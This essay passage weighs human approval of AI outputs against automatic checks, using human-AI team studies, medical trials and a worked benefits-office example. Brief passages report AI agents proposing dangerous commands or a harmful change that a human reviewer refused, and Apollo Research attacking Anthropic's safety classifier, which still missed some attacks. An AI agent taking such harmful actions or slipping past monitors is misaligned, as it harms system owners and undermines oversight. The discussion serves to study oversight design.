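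The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), using almost entirely different studies, and found a shortfall of 0.35. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The data therefore probably contain some mistakes, but newer AI has still not removed the problem.

In medicine, this finding has become an argument for removing the doctor from some decisions. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors (August 2026), argues that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having them correct its errors will probably make care worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay cites a study in which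 OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors, as the medical reference service Epocrates notes. Two of its authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, also have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

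Other medical results are more mixed. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for real cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Access to an AI improved their plans, but the physicians left out many of its good suggestions and scored below leading models working alone. If they had included those suggestions, the combined plans would have outperformed both the physicians' actual plans and the models'. But the AI systems working alone gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly by omitting something important.

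*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians with AI did about as well as the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Peng Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that clinician-AI teams seldom did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the review also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed over to the other, as happens at the approval stage.

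All these studies compare average performance, which is the wrong measure for some approvers. For example, a reviewer might make five small mistakes in 1,000 cases but stop one action that would have wiped out a company's records. She would lower average performance but still be worth her salary.

### What an automatic check can miss

A second AI model may have the same blind spots as the first. If both treat arrears as ordinary income, the check will approve the decision to refuse the cleaner every time. Using a model from another company may not help, because *AutoAnalysis* warns that models from different families can make similar errors.

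People and AI models often make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. But the study combined diagnoses from people and machines, and an approver who reads only the AI's draft has no diagnosis of her own to contribute.

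Using Anthropic's testers alongside the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) that it missed. The commands it missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, at least for people clicking through prompts.

Fixed rules avoid the problem of two models judging alike. According to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, AWS Greenlight, the product Garman was launching, turns a company's written policies into rules that an agent can't break and checks them for gaps and conflicts. Such rules could reliably stop any refund over 500 euros, but they would catch the error in the cleaner's claim only if somebody had thought to write one about arrears.

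One advantage of an automatic check is that a repair applies to every later decision. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, it still missed 7%.

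Somebody must also answer for the decision. Brandwine's solution is "accountability end to end", which means that if his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he is responsible, even if he never saw the script. Blaming the person who chose how to use the agent seems fairer than blaming a reviewer with two minutes per case. The Next Web reports that IBM goes further and warns that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

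Naming an owner works well enough inside a company, but the cleaner also needs a person who will reopen her file, explain the refusal and change it. There is also little evidence on whether named owners take more care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability but rarely tested it.

Some decisions depend on value judgments, such as whether two people who share a flat count as a couple. Software could apply one reading of the rules to every claim, but somebody has to choose that reading, and the choice determines who gets less money. That is a good reason for people to set the policy and hear objections, but not for a caseworker to sign 210 drafts a day, because she has no time to weigh any of them.

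In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues that for now a physician must stay involved, because the work in question is "the delivery of health care to people". Patients may well want a doctor to explain a diagnosis and discuss which risks to accept, but a doctor could do both without also checking the AI's diagnosis for errors.

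Human reviewers can stop serious errors. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed. We can't estimate a catch rate from one case, but it shows that human review is sometimes more than a formality.

After outages that lost it orders, Amazon also required additional reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This can be reconciled with Brandwine's argument, because he objects to asking people for the same small approval over and over. A senior engineer who reviews a whole change has fewer decisions to make and more to examine in each.

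### Automating the routine and keeping people for the rest

Many organisations could have software check routine outputs and people decide the cases that are rare, irreversible or contested. Claude Code works roughly like this. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

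Suppose 40 of the benefits office's 1,000 drafts are wrong. Thirty contain ordinary slips, such as a mistyped figure, and ten contain a misreading of an irregular income, as in the cleaner's case. An automatic check catches 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings. A caseworker with two minutes per draft catches 15% of each. With eight minutes per draft, she catches 70% of the misreadings. The office can identify the 100 claims with irregular income in advance.

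| Arrangement | Slips that escape | Misreadings that escape | All escaped errors | Caseworkers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers approve every draft | 25.5 | 8.5 | 34 | 33 hours |
| Automatic check only | 3 | 10 | 13 | None |
| Automatic check, and caseworkers read the 100 irregular claims | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 hours |

The automatic check outperforms the approvers overall, but it can't detect misreadings, so they all get through and people with irregular incomes are slightly worse off than before. Using the check and the approvers together lets the fewest errors through and takes less than half the time the approvers spend now.

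Some evidence supports dividing the work between people and AI. *AutoAnalysis* compared human-AI pairs with the stronger partner working alone, and pairs that handled different parts of a task did better by this measure than other pairs. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance.

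The weak point is deciding which cases go to a person. If nobody at the office has realised that arrears are a problem, the cleaner's claim counts as routine and no caseworker sees it. Sending caseworkers the AI's low-confidence cases wouldn't help either if the AI gets arrears wrong with high confidence. The office can't wait for claimants to object, since many people with a good case never appeal.

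The office therefore also has to read a random sample of the routine claims. If 1% of them contain an error nobody anticipated, and a caseworker who reads 50 a day catches 70% of such errors, she has about an 83% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. The office can then start sending that kind of claim to a person.

### Whether the people who remain can still judge

In some ways, the new job suits people better. One in ten drafts on irregular claims is wrong, compared with one in 25 of all drafts, so the caseworker finds errors more often and has more reason to keep looking, as well as time to read the file.

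If an automatic check handles the ordinary cases, caseworkers no longer see them. A caseworker notices an odd payslip partly because she has seen hundreds of normal ones, and a new colleague would usually learn on easy claims before moving to hard ones. If the remaining staff lose their skill, or never acquire it, the office may send its most difficult cases to people who are worse at them than the AI. The human-AI pairs in the 2024 analysis did worst under those conditions. Emanuel and his co-authors expect physicians' skills to decline for this reason, though evidence of deskilling among experienced doctors is still limited.

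Feedback that gives people the right answer after each case may help them work better with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten of the 74 papers had included a condition with such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. On average, human–AI pairs that received feedback did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, while pairs without feedback did worse by 0.17. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with pairs that received feedback 0.30 above the stronger partner and those without it 0.31 below.

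The evidence that feedback made the difference is tentative, because no study had varied feedback alone. If feedback does help, the discouraging average result is due more to experiments that gave people no chance to learn when the AI was wrong than to people's own limits.

Rare and irreversible decisions provide the least feedback. Their results may take years to appear, and nobody can observe what the rejected option would have led to. The office would have to give caseworkers practice on old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and have them decide a regular share of ordinary claims without the AI. It could use the same claims to find out whether caseworkers are still better than the AI at the cases sent to them. If they aren't, adding their signatures would recreate the problem the office set out to solve.

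This limits how many people the office can let go. Its five caseworkers together now approve about 1,000 drafts a day. Reading the irregular claims would occupy about two of them and the random sample one more, leaving two whose jobs managers might cut to save money. Deciding a claim without the AI takes 42 minutes, whether for practice or because the system has failed. On a day when it fails, three caseworkers could decide about 30 claims, and all five only about 50.
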